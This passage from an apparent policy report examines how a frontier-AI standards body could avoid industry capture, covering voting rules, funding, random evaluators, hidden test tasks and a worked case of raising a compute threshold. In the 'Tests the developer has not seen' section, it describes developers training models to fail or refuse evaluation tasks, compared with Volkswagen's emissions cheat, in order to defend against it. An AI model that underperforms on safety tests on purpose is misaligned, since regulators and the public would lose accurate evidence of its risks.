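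| Rule on a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors | Public votes a united industry needs to pass a change | Public votes it needs to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (12 votes) | 2 | 1 |
| Two-thirds (15 votes) | 5 | 0 |
| 12 votes, including at least 7 public ones | 7 | 1 |
| Scheduled change takes effect unless 12 governors, including at least 7 public ones, vote to stop it | No vote needed | 7 |

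The third rule stops the industry from passing a change with the help of two friendly public governors, but it doesn't stop the industry from blocking one. The fourth rule addresses blocking, but only for changes already on a schedule.

FINRA's real board is a little different. After its 2024 elections, FINRA announced a board of 23, with 12 public governors, 10 from industry and the chief executive. The board now has 22 seats, 11 of them public. A majority is still 12, so the 10 industry governors need two more votes, but one of those can come from the chief executive. The chairman, who can put items on the agenda, is an industry governor from the brokerage firm Raymond James.

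Absences matter even more, because under FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote*, the board can act when a majority of its members are present, including at least half of the public governors, and it decides by a majority of those at the meeting. If all ten industry governors attend with only six public ones, the industry can pass a rule alone by 10 votes to 6. Even with the chief executive present, three missing public governors are enough, because the industry then has 10 of 19 votes. If each public governor independently missed one meeting in ten and the others always came, at least three public governors would be absent from about 9 percent of meetings. An AI body can avoid the problem by counting votes as a share of the full board and requiring a fixed number of independent votes for any change.

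### Separate money for standards and tests

Money can influence both those who write a standard and those who apply it. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would therefore split the work in three. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

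Developers that fund their own evaluators have been compared to bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Evidence from the 1970s supports the comparison. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher during those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match.

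Neutral funding is hard to find. Congress can cut an appropriation, and a foundation's wealth may come from AI shares. Thomas's levy on companies that supply computing power would fail the Council authors' test, since Google and Microsoft are also AI companies. But writing standards costs far less than testing. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, ten specialists would cost $10 million a year, which a modest endowment or a multiyear appropriation could cover.

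The Council proposal would also have developers commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. A company then couldn't quietly withdraw either one after an unwelcome decision. The drawback is that the body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a valuable target for spies.

### Evaluators the companies do not choose

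Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool removes their reason to please the companies they test. The Gujarat experiment makes these the best-supported safeguards discussed here, though it tested them together with repeat measurements.

Current plans mostly give companies influence over their evaluators. The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. The bill would at least require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

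Random assignment works less well when there are few evaluators, but it still helps. Suppose four organizations can test a model for hacking ability, and two of them are lenient. A developer free to choose will pick a lenient one every time, while a random draw will select a lenient one only half the time. If the body draws two evaluators and uses the higher score, the chance that both are lenient is one in six. The second test costs more and gives more people access to an unreleased model.

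Evaluators can also check each other. The Cato Institute suggests cross audits and public performance measures to reveal which evaluators are too permissive or too strict. A body could have each evaluator test the same older model every year and publish the spread of results.

### Tests the developer has not seen

In most AI benchmarks, keeping the tasks secret stops developers from inflating their scores. With a safety threshold, developers have a reason to want a low score, because it keeps a model exempt. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying skill intact.

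Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. The cars' software detected the official laboratory test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during that test. The fraud began to come to light after engineers at West Virginia University measured exhaust from cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would help with the first tests, so the companies with the most at stake would know what their models will be tested on. Good secret tasks are expensive, and outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. The body can make mistakes easier to find by publishing retired tasks and letting a specialist with no stake in the result inspect those still in use.

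### Published reasons and dissents

Companies have an advantage in technical arguments that few outsiders follow. To reduce that advantage, the body should publish, for each change, the figures it considered, the data behind them, the companies' submissions, the author of each draft and every governor's vote. A governor who votes no should be able to attach written reasons. The Financial Accounting Standards Board publishes its members' dissents with its standards. When a dissent explains why a test was too easy, the supervisor knows what to examine.

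No study shows that publishing dissents prevents capture, and too much openness can discourage dissent. In 1993, the Federal Reserve began publishing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, with a delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that committee members then became less willing to voice disagreement in those meetings. A standards body could publish votes and written reasons but not a word-for-word record.

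Some evidence will also have to stay secret. The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. It recommends that the body define these levels before its first sensitive finding, because otherwise the classified part tends to grow.

### Limits on changing sides

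Limits on moving between developers and the body make it harder for a company to reward a helpful official with a job. The evidence is mixed on how much such rewards influence officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. The position of an official who decides how strictly to test a future employer's model seems more like the patent examiners' position.

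A common rule requires staff to wait a year before they join a company they regulated. In AI, a year is long enough for an engineer's knowledge to become outdated, so a body that imposed the wait would probably have to pay departing engineers during it. If the body had 36 engineers at $1 million each and a fifth of them left each year, this would cost about $7 million a year.

Thomas would keep expertise current by having member companies lend engineers to the committees that draft rules. These engineers should not work on a counting rule or test that could decide whether their own employer is covered. The Council on Foreign Relations paper also proposes building stable careers in evaluation, so that fewer people use it as a stepping stone to a job at an AI developer. This is slower than borrowing staff but probably does more in the long run.

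### Updates that happen by default

If the threshold changes automatically on a schedule, companies no longer benefit from delay. To stop an update, they would have to win a vote rather than just prolong the discussion.

Federal wage and pension rules give a rough idea of how much a default can matter. Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975, including in most years after 2009. The federal minimum wage changes only when Congress acts, and it stayed at $7.25 from 2009 through 2025. Disagreement in Congress rather than capture may explain the freeze, but a captured board would produce the same pattern.

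Automatic updates save time, but they carry out bad decisions as reliably as good ones. The rule could limit each automatic change to, say, a factor of three and require a full review before anything larger. It also has to specify whether the threshold moves up or down, which depends on the threshold's purpose. If that purpose isn't stated, an automatic update could move the threshold the way the industry wants without the industry having to push for it.

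### A supervisor that can write the rule itself

Sometimes a board refuses to propose anything. The game-theory model and the experiment in Prague suggest that the backstop Thomas favors makes such stalling less attractive, but only if the supervisor has the staff to carry out the threat.

The same power lets a political appointee override technical judgments, so Thomas would confine the supervisor to the SRO's subject matter. The supervisor would also have to take public comment on its requests, give reasons for its rules and face court review. Each of these steps gives a company another chance to delay by suing, so an interim threshold should apply until the case ends.

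The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no supervisor to do this. Its charter could partly compensate by setting a strict threshold that takes effect if the board misses a deadline. The founders could still amend the charter unless they gave independent governors a veto over amendments.

### Warning signs

Even with good safeguards, outsiders need to be able to detect capture. Each sign in the table can also have an innocent explanation, which an investigator has to rule out before calling it capture.

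| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A revision exempts a member's model shortly before its release | The scheduled review happened to fall then | See who chose the date, and whether the method gives the same figure without that model |
| A counting rule changes between reviews | Developers began using a new training technique | Recount every recent model under both rules and see who gains |
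| Scores bunch just below the cut-off | The models really are similar | Have another evaluator repeat the tests with unseen tasks |
| Outside testers keep finding more capability than developers report | The outsiders have newer methods | Run both sets of methods on the same model |
| Looser rules pass faster than stricter ones | The evidence for strictness is harder to gather | Separate time spent waiting for data from time spent waiting for a vote |
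| Independent governors never oppose the industry | Staff settle disagreements before the vote | Look for changed drafts and withdrawn proposals |
| Staff join a company soon after a decision that helped it | Few other employers need their skills | Compare their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed |
| A member cuts its funding after a strict decision | The company is short of money | See whether it cut similar spending elsewhere |
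| The final text matches a company's submission | The company had the best idea | Ask outsiders to reproduce the evidence for it |

The body has to keep the relevant records, such as waiting times and early drafts, from the start, or nobody will be able to compare them years later. The supervisor, or a journalist, also has to be able to see them.

Some signs of capture become useful sooner than others. A frontier body may cover only a dozen or so new models a year, so bunching below the cut-off could take years to show up statistically. An investigator can check a suspicious counting rule within days by recounting models that already exist. A developer's refusal to let a second evaluator repeat a test also deserves more weight than engineers moving between AI companies, because such moves are common and the refusal is harder to justify.

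### Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27

Suppose it is January 2028, the threshold is still 10^26 FLOP, and a group of medium-sized developers asks to raise it to 10^27. A supervisor sets the threshold, and an SRO advises the supervisor. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 47 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by then and 10 will exceed 10^27, so the change would exempt about 37 models.

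The supervisor first looks up the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to keep pace with the leading companies, the growth of their training runs may justify the request. At fivefold growth a year, those runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. The supervisor mainly has to check that growth rate and whether it has held since the last revision.

If the purpose is to cover a fixed capability, better algorithms weaken the request because they are a reason to lower the threshold. The request can succeed only if 10^26 was too strict from the start, or if better defenses have made the same capability less dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo offer a sample clause for such cases, requiring the regulator to exclude models it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The rest of the example assumes this purpose and a clause like this one.

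The applicants then have to supply a public file, with any dangerous details in a confidential annex. It contains:

- a list of all 37 models, with their developers, training compute and the method of counting
- test results for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, including failed and discarded runs
- any serious incident involving one of the models, and how long each has been in use
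- the cost of the current duties and the savings each developer expects
- the case for less drastic choices, such as 3 × 10^26 or lighter duties between 10^26 and 10^27

Opponents have to declare their interests too. The developers of the ten largest models stay covered either way, and some of them may want smaller rivals to keep paying for compliance. Their safety warnings could be correct, but they need to be checked as carefully as the applicants' reassurances.

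Evaluators that the supervisor chose at random now test the models. If they examined only 12 of the 37, also at random, and found nothing dangerous, that would sound reassuring. But if six of the 37 were dangerous, a sample of 12 would miss all six about 8 percent of the time:

(31/37) × (30/36) × … × (20/26) ≈ 0.08.

Several models could therefore still be dangerous even if the sample turned up none. The evaluators should run a quick held-out test on all 37 models, then thoroughly study those that score near the cut-off and a few of the others. They should use the most effective known harness, and different evaluators should repeat some of the tests.

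Even a clean result for all 37 models is not enough, because the new threshold would also exempt models that developers have not yet trained. If training efficiency triples in a year, a model just below 10^27 in January 2029 could do what takes almost 3 × 10^27 in January 2028. Tests on the 37 models would not cover that later model, so a permanent increase based only on existing models would fail even if every company had behaved honestly.

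Several signs would stop the review until someone explained them:

- A developer refuses access to one of the 37 models.
- A repeat test shows a dangerous capability that the first one missed.
- The SRO changes how it counts synthetic data while the request is pending.
- Records show that one company wrote the proposal and plans to release a model of 8 × 10^26 the following month.

The last of these might only mean that the company was the first to notice a real problem with the rule. The supervisor could let the review continue but delay any exemption for that company's model until separate evaluators had tested it.

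Next, the SRO's board votes on its advice. Suppose ten industry governors and two public governors support 10^27, and the other ten public governors oppose it. The proposal would pass 12 to 10 under a simple majority, but it fails under a rule that requires seven public votes. The supervisor receives the result with the dissents and can see that ten of the twelve governors without a stake opposed the proposal.

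The supervisor still makes the final decision. It reruns some of the tests, then has 60 days to approve, change or reject the figure and publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the threshold stays at 10^26. This default keeps some harmless models subject to the duties for a few more months, which costs their developers money but does not expose the public to unchecked models.

An honest proposal for 10^27 would probably be narrower than the original request. It might show that outside evaluators found no dangerous capability in 35 of the 37 models, which all scored well below the cut-off, and that repeat tests agreed. The other two would stay covered individually. New models between 10^26 and 10^27 would still have to register and take the quick test before release, but would face the more expensive duties only if they came close to the cut-off. Arnold and Bernardo recommend both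 tiered duties and a compute threshold that serves as a first filter for capability tests.

The change would also expire after a year unless the supervisor renewed it on new evidence. In the meantime, evaluators would retest some of the exempt models with newer methods. If a retested model crossed the cut-off, its developer would face the full duties at once, and the supervisor would have to reconsider the 10^27 figure without waiting for the end of the year.
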